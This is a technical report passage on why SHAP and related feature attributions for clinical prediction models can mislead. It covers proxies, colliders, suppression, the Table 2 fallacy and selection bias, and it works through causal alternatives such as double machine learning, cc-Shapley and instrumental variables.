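The model's four features were smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. It had no information about diabetes, and all its data came from hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues trained it on 20,000 simulated records with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On 100,000 new records it had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies. They computed SHAP values for everyone in the training data, using 5,000 of those records as the background distribution.

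| Feature | Role in the diagram | What SHAP showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect on kidney disease | Higher predicted risk; the strongest association of the four |
| Hypertension | Direct cause | A much larger contribution than smoking |
| Age | Direct cause, raises risk | Older age lowered the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Cause, through hypertension | The least important feature |

Like salt in the earlier stroke example, smoking came last because the model already included its mediator, hypertension. Insulin was a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of its attribution would harm patients without preventing any kidney disease.

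The sign for age flipped because the sample included only hospital patients. Older people go into hospital for many reasons, while a younger patient is more likely to be there with kidney disease. The earlier example of diabetes and gallbladder inflammation involves the same mechanism. The negative association is real among these patients, and Carriero and colleagues say it could be worth keeping in a model for use in similar hospitals.

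They built the diagram to produce these results, so the simulation can't show how often such errors occur in practice. It does show that a well-calibrated model with a respectable AUROC can have all of them. It also undermines the common practice of having doctors check whether a model's attributions make medical sense. The age result looks wrong but accurately describes the patients, while the insulin result could look sensible to someone who assumed that insulin was harming the kidneys.

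Carriero and colleagues interpret the results using statistician Galit Shmueli's framework, which separates three reasons for building a statistical model. Description summarises patterns in the available data. Prediction aims to estimate future patients' risks accurately and can use any feature that helps. Explanation concerns cause and effect, including what would happen to a patient who stopped smoking. They argue that the output of "explainable AI" is description, despite its name. It describes how a model combines its inputs and, through the model, the data it was trained on.

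The distinction matters because patients usually want the third kind of answer. Someone told by a cardiologist that they have a high ten-year risk of heart disease will want to know why, and what they can do about it. SHAP values can show which entries raised the score. As the terms were used earlier, description covers reliance and association, but explanation requires an effect.

### Breakfast and the glucose test

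In the hospital simulation, insulin and age were associated with kidney disease. But in Martin and Haufe's blood glucose example, the amount of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast has no association with diabetes. As before, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the person has diabetes, plus random noise.

To interpret a reading $G$ from someone who ate $C$ units, a good model subtracts the contribution of breakfast. What remains, $G-0.4C$, averages 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in those with it, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Bayes' theorem then gives

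$$P(\text{diabetes}\mid G,C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4\,(G-0.4C-109.3)}}.$$

The probability is one half when $G-0.4C$ is 109.3, slightly above the midpoint of 105 because diabetes is the less common condition. Carbohydrate has a negative coefficient because of the collider effect described earlier.

Take a patient with a reading of 140 who ate 90 units. The predictions that go into the Shapley formula are:

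| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Carbohydrate only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61% |
| Both | 11% |

Adding carbohydrate first doesn't change the predicted probability, but adding it after glucose lowers the probability by 50 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −25 points, and glucose's is +21. These are conditional values, but carbohydrate's marginal value would also be negative, because the model's formula lowers the risk for a larger breakfast. A reader who saw the plot without knowing the background could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

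Statisticians call this suppression. A suppressor improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Under the example's assumptions, adding breakfast to a model that uses only glucose raises the AUC from about 0.977 to 0.998, so a developer would be right to keep breakfast in the model.

Suppression is much older than SHAP and occurs in the simplest regressions. In a linear regression with two features, if carbohydrate has zero correlation with the outcome, its standardised coefficient is

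$$\beta_C=-\frac{r_{GC}\,r_{GY}}{1-r_{GC}^2},$$

where $r_{GC}$ is its correlation with glucose and $r_{GY}$ is the correlation between glucose and diabetes. These are about 0.50 and 0.71 in the example, so the coefficient is −0.47. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* calls this pattern classical suppression.

Definitions of a suppressor vary, and some conflict. Martin and Haufe use the term for any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider, as in breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. Under this definition, a suppressor can also be a cause of the outcome. In their second simulation, raising BMI from 25 to 35 increases the risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%. The model also includes two blood sugar measurements, which both BMI and diabetes affect. BMI on its own is positively associated with diabetes, but its overall Shapley values are negative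 because the negative associations at a fixed blood sugar level outweigh the positive one. This is a concern for cohort studies, where researchers routinely put BMI and blood sugar into the same model.

One remedy is to score each feature alone, by comparing the average outcome at its observed value with the overall average. Breakfast then gets a score of exactly zero, and BMI gets a positive score. In the hospital simulation, smoking's score would also include the association previously attributed to hypertension.

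But scoring each feature separately misses joint effects. Martin and Haufe use an outcome that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither helps predict the outcome alone, but the two together determine it. (The paper specifies values of 0 and 1, but then each feature is informative alone.) Scoring features separately also leaves confounding in place, so insulin would still look harmful. It also cannot undo the selection of hospital patients, which happened before anyone computed a score.

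Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy, a variant called cc-Shapley that intervenes on the other features instead of observing them, but it needs a causal diagram.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists faced a version of this problem long before they used SHAP. The second table in a typical epidemiology paper often lists the adjusted estimates from a regression, with one row for the exposure under study and one for each adjustment variable, such as age, sex or smoking. Westreich and Greenland (2013) warned in *The Table 2 Fallacy* against interpreting all these estimates in the same way.

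Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. In their diagram, age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV, and all three affect the risk of stroke. A regression on HIV, smoking and age is right for estimating the effect of HIV, because smoking and age are its confounders. But HIV is a mediator of the effect of smoking, so the coefficient for smoking leaves out any harm that smoking causes through HIV. The coefficient for age likewise leaves out any effect that runs through smoking or HIV.

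Things get worse if an unmeasured variable $U$ affects both smoking and stroke:

| Coefficient | Meaning without $U$ | Meaning with $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Effect that bypasses HIV | No longer an effect, because $U$ confounds it |
| Age | Effect that bypasses smoking and HIV | No longer an effect, because smoking is a collider between age and $U$ |

An invented linear version shows the size of the error. Let smoking be the sum of age, $U$ and noise, all independent with a variance of 1. Let HIV depend on smoking, age and its own noise, and let the stroke risk score equal HIV plus $U$, so that smoking and age affect the score only through HIV. A regression on HIV, smoking and age gives coefficients of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The HIV coefficient is correct, but the other two make smoking look harmful and age look protective, however large the sample, when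 both direct effects are zero.

The same problem affects interactions. Suppose HIV raises the risk of stroke more among smokers than among non-smokers. Westreich and Greenland point out that this difference could be real but due entirely to $U$, so that quitting smoking would not reduce the harm from HIV. The interaction would then be statistical but not causal. The same could be true of this report's opening case, even if everyone had taken part. People who still live alone at 80 may be those healthy enough to do so, and their health, rather than their living arrangements, might keep their risk flat.

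*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the fallacy to using a single model that adjusts every feature for all the others. An adjustment that removes confounding for one feature may block part of the effect of a second and create a false association for a third. Estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model, according to *Reflection on modern methods*. In the HIV example without $U$, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model with smoking and age but not HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone.

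Epidemiologists disagree about whether to report the extra rows. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says they are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if the authors state which kind of effect each one estimates, since the direct effect of smoking, for example, can help other researchers judge how much bias a study without smoking data might have. Westreich and Greenland's position seems better for a study with a well-supported diagram and two or three covariates, but it is hard to see how anyone could follow it for a model with 50 features.

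A SHAP summary plot can be misread in the same way as a Table 2 of regression coefficients, and it often covers many more features. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model are calculated directly from its coefficients, so any error in interpreting a coefficient also applies to the SHAP values. Carriero and colleagues make the same point about models that are transparent by design. Readers can see how a regression or a small decision tree uses a feature, but the adjustment may still be wrong for that feature. Researchers need a causal diagram to decide, separately for each feature, which others to adjust for.

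## Assumptions that permit a causal reading

A researcher can estimate the effect of one feature from observational data if four conditions hold:

- The intervention is well defined. "Living alone" is too vague as it stands, because an 80-year-old could stop living alone by moving in with a daughter, taking in a lodger or entering a care home, and these could affect their health differently.
- No unmeasured confounding remains after adjustment for a chosen set of variables, called the adjustment set.
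- The adjustment set contains no consequences of the feature.
- The groups overlap, meaning that at every combination of values in the adjustment set, some people have each value of the feature. If nobody with advanced dementia lives alone, the data contain no information about how living alone affects people with advanced dementia.

*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) gives a similar list and adds that one person's exposure must not affect another's outcome, an assumption that can fail for infectious diseases. Researchers can check overlap by counting people. They can't test for unmeasured confounding with observational data alone, so they have to argue from subject knowledge that none remains.

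Khademi and Honavar apply these conditions to a model's output, so their results describe what the model relies on. Inferring an effect on the disease requires the conditions to hold for the disease itself.

### Back-door adjustment and partial dependence

If the conditions hold for a feature $X_j$ and an adjustment set $W$, Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment formula gives the average outcome after an intervention:

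$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_j=x)]=\sum_w \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j=x,\,W=w]\;P(W=w).$$

A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the feature. In the earlier depression example, if chronic pain causes both inactivity and depression, there is a back-door path from inactivity through pain to depression. Suppose that inactivity also contributes to depression, and that half of the 1,000 people have chronic pain:

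| | Depressed, among people with pain | Depressed, among people without pain |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 180 of 400 (45%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Active | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

These figures add up to the earlier ones, with depression in 40% of inactive people and 10% of active people, but the difference within each column is 15 points instead of 30. The formula gives the two columns equal weight because half the people have pain. It predicts a depression rate of 32.5% if everyone were inactive and 17.5% if everyone were active. Getting everyone to exercise would therefore lower the rate from 25% to 17.5%, not to 10%.

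A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For each value $x$, the software enters $x$ for everyone in the dataset, leaves their other features $X_{-j}$ unchanged and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x,X_{-j})\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP uses the same average when only feature $j$ is known. Zhao and Hastie point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this average is the back-door formula, with all the model's other features as the adjustment set. A model that fits the table above, with inactivity and pain as its features, has a partial dependence of 17.5% for active people and 32.5% for inactive people, which is the correct causal answer.

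Zhao and Hastie set three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, subject knowledge in the form of a causal diagram, and a suitable way of plotting the result. The diagram matters most here. The same model's partial dependence for pain rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, a difference of 25 points. But pain also makes people inactive, and its total effect is 34 points, from 8% to 42%. The plot misses the other 9 points because it leaves everyone's activity unchanged. A reader who took the plots for inactivity and pain as total effects would be wrong only about pain. Readers can make the same mistake by treating every row of a Table 2 as a total effect.

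Good predictions on average are also not quite enough, because partial dependence, like marginal SHAP, relies on predictions for unrealistic combinations of values.

### A model of subscription renewals

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the documentation for the SHAP software. They fitted an XGBoost model with eight features to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare each feature's SHAP values with its true effect. The model had no information about how much a customer needs the product or how many bugs they have encountered, both of which affect renewal.

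The SHAP values for the state of the regional economy match its true effect well. The simulation draws this feature independently of everything else, so there is no back-door path and no other feature carries the same information. Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon in practice unless the data include experiments.

Advertising has no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the model predicts more renewals among customers on whom the company spends more. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or have had a recent upgrade, and both make renewal more likely. Both confounders are in the model, so it has the information needed for a correct answer. XGBoost doesn't make full use of it because it penalises complexity, and so tends to use one feature that summarises several causes.

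Double machine learning is designed for this situation. It estimates the effect of one feature in three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the feature from the adjustment set.
2. Fit another model that predicts the outcome from the same adjustment set.
3. Subtract both sets of predictions from the actual values, then regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature. The slope is the estimated effect.

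The depression example shows why this works. Among people with pain, 80% are inactive and 42% are depressed. Among people without pain, the figures are 20% and 8%. Counting inactivity and depression as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the remainders are:

| Group | Inactivity minus its prediction | Average depression minus its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive, with pain | 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.42 = 0.03 |
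| Active, with pain | 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 | 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 |
| Inactive, without pain | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 |
| Active, without pain | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 |

In every row, the last number is 0.15 times the one before it, so the slope is 0.15, the same 15 points as before. With dozens of variables, analysts replace these simple averages with flexible models. They usually fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the remainders on another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the estimate. Moderate errors in the two models add little bias to the slope, because the bias depends on products of those errors.

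For advertising, Dillon and colleagues got a P-value of 0.85, so they correctly found no evidence of an effect. But the overlap is limited, because in their code advertising spending can vary by no more than about 10% once a customer's usage and last upgrade are known. With so little variation, a high P-value might also be compatible with a sizeable effect, so someone analysing real data would need to look at the confidence interval.

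The effect of discounts is harder to estimate because customers who need the product less get bigger discounts, and need is not in the data. A larger discount makes renewal slightly more likely in the simulation, but the SHAP values have the opposite sign. Double machine learning also fails, estimating a large negative effect even after adjusting for all the other measured features. A better algorithm wouldn't help, but the company could offer discounts at random or look for past discounts that varied almost at random, such as those just above and below a sharp eligibility cut-off.

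The adjustment set can't contain every feature. Sales calls, for example, lead to further interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal. A model that includes both features attributes much of the calls' effect to the interactions, while a model with sales calls alone comes closer to estimating their full effect. Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for a related feature is generally safer when it could be either a confounder or a consequence, because adjustment tends to hide or split effects rather than create false ones. This is reasonable for choosing between a confounder and a mediator, but not if the feature might be a collider. In the earlier stroke example, adjusting for smoking made age look protective. The advice is therefore risky in health cohorts, where many features could be effects of the disease.

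### Causal Shapley values

Double machine learning estimates one effect at a time. Several other methods build causal information into scores for every feature at once. Take an inactive person with chronic pain, whose predicted risk of depression is 45%, compared with an average of 25%. The scores below are in percentage points:

| Method | Inactivity | Chronic pain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
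| Conditional SHAP | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Causal Shapley, pain causes inactivity | 5.25 | 14.75 | 20 |
| Causal Shapley, inactivity causes pain | 11.25 | 8.75 | 20 |
| cc-Shapley, pain causes inactivity | 9 | 14.75 | 23.75 |

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but change the average prediction that goes into it:

$$v(A)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_A=x_A)\bigr].$$

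The features outside $A$ take the values they would have after an intervention on the features in $A$. If pain causes inactivity, setting pain makes inactivity more likely and gives an average prediction of 42%, whereas setting inactivity leaves pain unchanged and gives 32.5%. The method can also divide a score into direct and indirect parts. Of pain's 14.75 points, 12.5 are direct and 2.25 come from its effect on inactivity. Marginal SHAP includes only the direct part.

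The method takes a fitted model and a causal diagram of the features as given. If the arrow between pain and inactivity is reversed, inactivity's score rises from 5.25 to 11.25 and it becomes the more important feature. The predictions are the same with either arrow, so checking them would not reveal the mistake. Heskes and colleagues can work with partial knowledge of the diagram, for example when they know only that one group of features comes before another. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes a benchmark in which causal Shapley values could use all the equations that generated the simulated data, which no cohort study has.

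Even with the right diagram, the score averages two different changes in the prediction, so it isn't the effect of an intervention. Setting pain alone raises the average prediction by 17 points, but setting it after inactivity raises the prediction by only 12.5.

The score also describes the model's predictions, including any confounding the model has learned. Even with a correct diagram of the eight subscription features, the score for discounts would therefore still have the wrong sign. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) criticise earlier causal explanation methods for assuming no unmeasured confounding between the features and the predictions.

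A related method, do-Shapley, uses the outcome in place of the model's prediction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* estimates do-Shapley values by fitting a causal model to a known diagram. The diagram can include unmeasured common causes, but it must show which variables they affect.

### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe treat the feature being scored differently from the others. Their method, cc-Shapley, observes that feature but intervenes on the rest:

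$$\phi^{cc}_j=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_j,\,do(x_A)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_A)]\Bigr).$$

For the patient who ate breakfast before a glucose test, this changes the carbohydrate score from −25 points to 0. Intervening on glucose removes the arrow from breakfast to glucose, so breakfast no longer carries information about diabetes. Glucose keeps its score of +21. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still gave carbohydrate a negative score, because both inputs affect the model's output. Do-Shapley gave both features zero, because neither causes diabetes.

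The scores no longer have to add up to the prediction. This patient's risk is 4 points below average, but the two cc-Shapley scores sum to +21.

The method removes associations that come from conditioning on a collider but not those that come from a confounder, so a non-zero cc-Shapley value is not evidence of an effect. In the depression example, inactivity gets 9 points partly because the calculation still compares the depression rate among inactive people (40%) with the overall rate (25%). Martin and Haufe deliberately leave such associations in so that useful signs of a disease, such as high glucose, keep their scores even though they don't cause it.

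cc-Shapley requires a known causal diagram and no hidden confounders. If a researcher wrongly drew breakfast and glucose as causes of diabetes, carbohydrate would get a negative score again. Martin and Haufe also tried the method on real measurements of eight proteins, using a published diagram. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive.

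### Learning the diagram from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, don't ask the researcher for a diagram. Their method works as follows:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any two that are independent given some of the others. It then adds arrowheads where the data allow.
2. Another algorithm, IDA, uses regressions to estimate the strength of each arrow. Multiplying these strengths along each path and adding up the paths gives a feature's total effect on the outcome.
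3. The method calculates Shapley values using the learned diagram, then multiplies each by the feature's share of all the total effects, ignoring their signs.
4. It rescales the scores so that they sum to the difference between the prediction and the average.

Ng and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise lung cancer risk and make people drink more coffee, while coffee has no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP, a standard SHAP algorithm, gave coffee a score of 1.95. Causal SHAP gave it zero because the learned diagram had no path from coffee to cancer. A real cause can therefore also get a score of zero if the PC algorithm misses a real arrow.

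Multiplying by the share of total effects distorts the scores even when the diagram is right. In the simulation, a unit of smoking adds 2 to the risk score and a unit of stress adds 1.2. A person who is one unit above average on both should get scores of 2 and 1.2. The formula instead gives 2.35 and 0.85, because it counts the strength of each cause twice.

The evidence for Causal SHAP from real data is weak. Ng and colleagues added features to a model of irritable bowel syndrome in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. The average AUC was 0.8594 with Causal SHAP's ranking and 0.8589 with the ranking from a version of SHAP that uses no causal information. This test also scores rankings by how well their features predict, so it couldn't have shown that the causal ranking was correct.

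### Using an instrumental variable

None of these approaches can recover the effect of discounts when customers' need for the product is unmeasured and the researcher has only the eight features. An instrumental variable can sometimes recover it. The instrument must affect or correlate with the feature of interest, not affect the outcome except through that feature, and be unrelated to the unmeasured confounders. Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments.

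In *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, Sun, Xia and Liu use an instrument to remove confounding from the model before they calculate attributions. They first model how the confounded feature varies with the instrument and the other features. They then fit the outcome model using values of that feature drawn from the first model instead of people's actual values, and apply SHAP to the result.

In their toy example, income equals education times working hours, plus ability, and ability also raises education. For a person with 1.5 units of education, compared with an average of 1, ordinary SHAP gives education 0.25 too much credit because education also stands in for ability. (The paper reports a score of 0.875 where the correct one is 0.625, but its equations imply 0.625 and 0.375. The excess is the same.)

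Another analysis, of the wages of 758 people, used the mother's education as the instrument. Measured against a model that included IQ and a test of knowledge about work as measures of ability, the error in education's attribution fell from about 56% with ordinary SHAP to about 16% with the instrument. The instrument is questionable, though, because educated mothers might also help their children through family contacts or pass on abilities that those tests don't capture.

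A small violation can cause a large error. Suppose each extra year of a mother's education adds 0.2 years to her child's education and also raises the child's income by 1% through contacts. A simple linear version of the method would overstate the return to a year of education by 1 / 0.2 = 5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that suitable instruments can be hard to find. Their theory also assumes that the unmeasured confounder has an additive effect on the outcome.

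### Attributing the confounding

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use Shapley values for a different question: which measured variables confound the comparison between people with and without a treatment? For each set of variables $A$, they define the remaining bias as

$$b(A)=\text{difference in outcome, adjusting only for }A\;-\;\text{effect, adjusting for all variables}.$$

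The Shapley formula then divides the bias of the unadjusted comparison among the variables. In the depression example, with inactivity as the treatment, the unadjusted difference is 30 points and the effect is 15. Pain is the only other variable, so it gets all 15 points of bias. This score measures how much pain distorts the comparison, not how much it contributes to depression.

In data from a randomised HIV trial, the scores were close to zero, as they should be when treatment is assigned at random. When Brockschmidt and colleagues added artificial confounding to the same data, the method identified the variables responsible. This is good evidence that the method can find measured confounders.

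The method can't reveal unmeasured confounders, because it assumes that adjusting for all the measured variables gives the correct answer. It can also mistake a mediator for a confounder. If inactivity causes pain and not the reverse, the full 30 points are the effect of inactivity, but the method would still attribute 15 of them to confounding. Brockschmidt and colleagues avoid this by requiring variables from before the treatment, which is difficult in a cohort that measures activity, pain and mood at a single visit.

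### Participants in place of the population

All these calculations use data from people who took part. When an analyst applies the back-door formula to a cohort, the result is

$$\sum_w \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j=x,\,W=w,\,S=1]\;P(W=w\mid S=1).$$

Neither term in the formula for the target population is conditional on participation ($S=1$). Double machine learning and the causal attribution methods also replace both terms with ones conditional on $S=1$, unless the researcher models selection. A correct diagram of pain, activity and depression isn't enough if it leaves out participation. Learning the diagram from the cohort doesn't solve this, since the PC algorithm may connect two variables that are associated only because both affected who enrolled. If people who were both inactive and depressed rarely joined, the counts in the depression table wouldn't represent the population, but each method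 would treat them as if they did.

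## How selective participation changes the associations a model learns

In the earlier depression table, 200 of the 500 inactive people have depression and 300 do not. Suppose 10% of people without depression enrol in a cohort, but only 5% of people with depression do. The cohort then has 30 inactive people without depression and 10 with it. A model fitted to the cohort would give inactive people a 25% risk of depression, although the population figure is 40%.

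### The participation ratio

Bayes' rule turns this example into a general formula. As before, $Y=1$ means having the outcome and $S=1$ means taking part. The risk among participants with features $x$ is

$$P(Y=1\mid x,S=1)=\frac{P(S=1\mid Y=1,x)\;P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(S=1\mid x)}.$$

The formula for $Y=0$ has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it. The odds among participants are therefore the population odds multiplied by the participation ratio,

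$$r(x)=\frac{P(S=1\mid Y=1,x)}{P(S=1\mid Y=0,x)},$$

which is the enrolment probability of people with features $x$ and the outcome, divided by that of people with the same features but without the outcome. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,S=1)}{P(Y=0\mid x,S=1)}=\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}+\ln r(x).$$

A well-fitted model learns the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the log-odds in the target population, and $\ln r(x)$ is the distortion. For the inactive people, $r(x) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5$, which halves the odds of depression from 0.67 to 0.33.

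Enrolment rates of 80% and 40% would have had the same effect as 10% and 5%. A low overall participation rate, such as UK Biobank's 5.45%, therefore doesn't distort associations by itself, and associations can still be distorted in a cohort with high participation.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, apply this identity when researchers discard part of a huge dataset to save computing time. The researchers choose the sampling rates, so they know $r(x)$ and can subtract its logarithm afterwards. In a volunteer cohort, $r(x)$ is unknown, and researchers can't calculate it from the cohort alone because they also need data on people who didn't take part. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives a corresponding formula for outcomes with more than two categories.

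### Enrolment that depends only on the model's features

Suppose older people enrol twice as often as younger people, but at each age people with and without the disease enrol equally often. Then $r(x)=1$ and its logarithm is zero. If age is in the model, the risk at each age is the same in the cohort as in the population.

Selective participation can change attributions even when the model stays the same, because attributions compare each person with a background distribution. For the model $f=2x$, where $x$ is 0 or 1, the marginal attribution is $2(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $x$ in the background. A person with $x=1$ gets 1.0 if the mean is 0.5, but only 0.4 if people with $x=1$ enrol more readily and raise the mean to 0.8. The average absolute attribution, which many papers use to rank features, falls from 1.0 to 0.64. A feature can therefore drop in the ranking just because participants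 resemble one another on it.

*VARSHAP* (2025) reports a related experiment in which changing the data in one region altered the SHAP values of a point far away, and calls this sensitivity an inherent flaw of SHAP. For cohort studies it seems more like a reporting problem, because "compared with the average participant" and "compared with the average adult" are both reasonable comparisons. A researcher with a representative sample of people's features could use that sample as the background and keep the model fitted to the cohort.

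### Enrolment that depends only on the outcome

Suppose the odds of a disease are 0.1 for younger people and 0.3 for older people, and the disease halves the chance of enrolling at any age. The odds in the cohort are then 0.05 and 0.15. The odds ratio is still 3, and the log-odds are lower by 0.69 in both groups. Case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease and a comparison group without it, rely on the odds ratio being unchanged by this kind of selection.

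A constant shift in the log-odds cancels out of every difference in the Shapley formula, so log-odds attributions don't change if the background stays the same. Attributions in percentage points do change, because the risk in this example falls from 9.1% to 4.8% in one age group and from 23.1% to 13.0% in the other, which shrinks the gap between them from 14 points to 8.

The odds ratio is less reliable if the model is too simple. Fithian and Hastie invent a rare disease for which eating oatmeal is harmful to people with a family history and protective for everyone else:

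| | Risk without oatmeal | Risk with oatmeal |
|---|---|---|
| No family history | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Family history | 1.8% | 27% |

The paper prints 0.37 for the last cell, but that is the odds, not the probability. Half the population eats oatmeal and 10% has a family history. Most cases occur in people with a family history, so a logistic regression without an interaction term gives oatmeal a coefficient of 1.4, which makes it look harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, people without a family history have more influence on the fit, and the coefficient becomes −0.83. Including the interaction would avoid this reversal.

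The example is extreme. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, expect only small biases when the model is slightly wrong.

Diagnosing a condition by a cut-off can also bias the associations a model learns. Suppose doctors diagnose depression above a certain symptom score, and each extra point makes people less likely to enrol. If inactive people with a diagnosis tend to have higher scores than active people with a diagnosis, they will enrol less often, so $r(x)$ depends on activity even though activity has no direct effect on enrolment. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* finds that the resulting bias is very small when the score only weakly affects who is in the data, but grows as that effect gets stronger and more people are missing.

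### Enrolment that depends on a feature and the outcome

Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, argue that selective participation can bias associations as well as estimates of how common a disease is. Researchers often accept that the prevalence estimates are biased but assume that the associations are not. In terms of the identity, that assumption holds for odds ratios if $r(x)$ is constant and fails if $r(x)$ varies with the features.

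Keep the population odds of 0.1 and 0.3, but let the disease deter only older people:

| | Enrolment without the disease | Enrolment with the disease | $r(x)$ | Odds in the population | Odds in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 8% | 8% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Older | 8% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Halving enrolment among older people with the disease cuts the odds ratio from 3 to 1.5. If older people make up half the background sample, the marginal attribution for being older falls from 0.55 to 0.20 on the log-odds scale. If older people with the disease enrolled at a quarter of the usual rate, the odds ratio would be 0.75, and being older would look protective.

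Age and disease can both affect enrolment without changing the odds ratio, provided that their effects multiply. Suppose being older multiplies the chance of enrolling by 0.75 and having the disease multiplies it by 0.5. If 8% of younger people without the disease enrol, the rates are 6% for older people without it, 4% for younger people with it and 3% for older people with it. The participation ratio is 0.5 at both ages, so the odds ratio remains 3. This could happen if enrolment requires two separate steps, such as answering a letter, which older people do less often, and travelling to a clinic, which ill people do less often.

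Bartlett and colleagues also show that a single regression can estimate one feature's coefficient correctly and another's incorrectly. If enrolment depends on age and disease, but not on smoking given age and disease, then $r(x)$ varies only with age. A correctly specified logistic regression on age and smoking will estimate the smoking coefficient without bias, but the age coefficient will generally be wrong.

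### Measuring the bias with an enrolment model

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, work out the bias for several kinds of regression. They assume a log-additive model of enrolment,

$$\ln P(S=1\mid X,Y)=\delta_0+\delta_1X+\delta_2Y+\delta_3XY.$$

Here $\delta_0$ sets the baseline enrolment rate, $\delta_1$ is the effect of the feature on log enrolment when $Y=0$, and $\delta_2$ is the effect of the outcome when $X=0$. The interaction $\delta_3$ measures how far their joint effect departs from multiplication. For a binary outcome, subtracting the equation for $Y=0$ from the equation for $Y=1$ gives $\ln r(x)=\delta_2+\delta_3x$, so $\delta_2$ shifts the intercept and $\delta_3$ changes the slope. Similar results hold for the other two regressions:

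| Regression | Coefficient in the population | Coefficient among participants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, for a yes-or-no outcome | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1+\delta_3$ |
| Linear, for a normally distributed outcome | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1+\delta_3\sigma^2$ |
| Poisson, for a count | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1+\delta_3$ |

In the example where the disease deters only older people, $\delta_3$ is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the coefficient for being older falls from 1.10 to 0.41.

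In the linear case, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome among people with the same feature value. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 among both smokers and non-smokers, and each extra unit of blood pressure lowers the chance of enrolling by about 1% for non-smokers and 2% for smokers, so that $\delta_3=-0.01$. Average blood pressure is then 2.25 units too low among non-smoking participants and 4.5 units too low among smoking participants. The estimated difference between smokers and non-smokers is therefore too low by 0.01 × 225 = 2.25 units. The bias is larger for more variable outcomes because there is more variation for selection to act on.

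These results also hold for several features. In the logistic model, the bias in each feature's coefficient equals the coefficient of the interaction between that feature and the outcome in the enrolment model. Interactions between two features in the enrolment model don't add bias. The next section covers enrolment that depends jointly on two features and the outcome.

Selective enrolment can change the risk ratio even when it leaves the odds ratio unchanged. When the disease halved enrolment at every age, the odds ratio stayed at 3, but the risk ratio rose from 23.1 / 9.1 = 2.54 to 13.0 / 4.8 = 2.74. It rose because halving the odds nearly halves a small probability but reduces a larger one by a smaller proportion. The bias in a risk ratio therefore depends on $\delta_2$ as well as $\delta_3$. It disappears if the outcome doesn't affect enrolment, or if $\delta_3$ is zero and the feature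 has no association with the outcome in the population.

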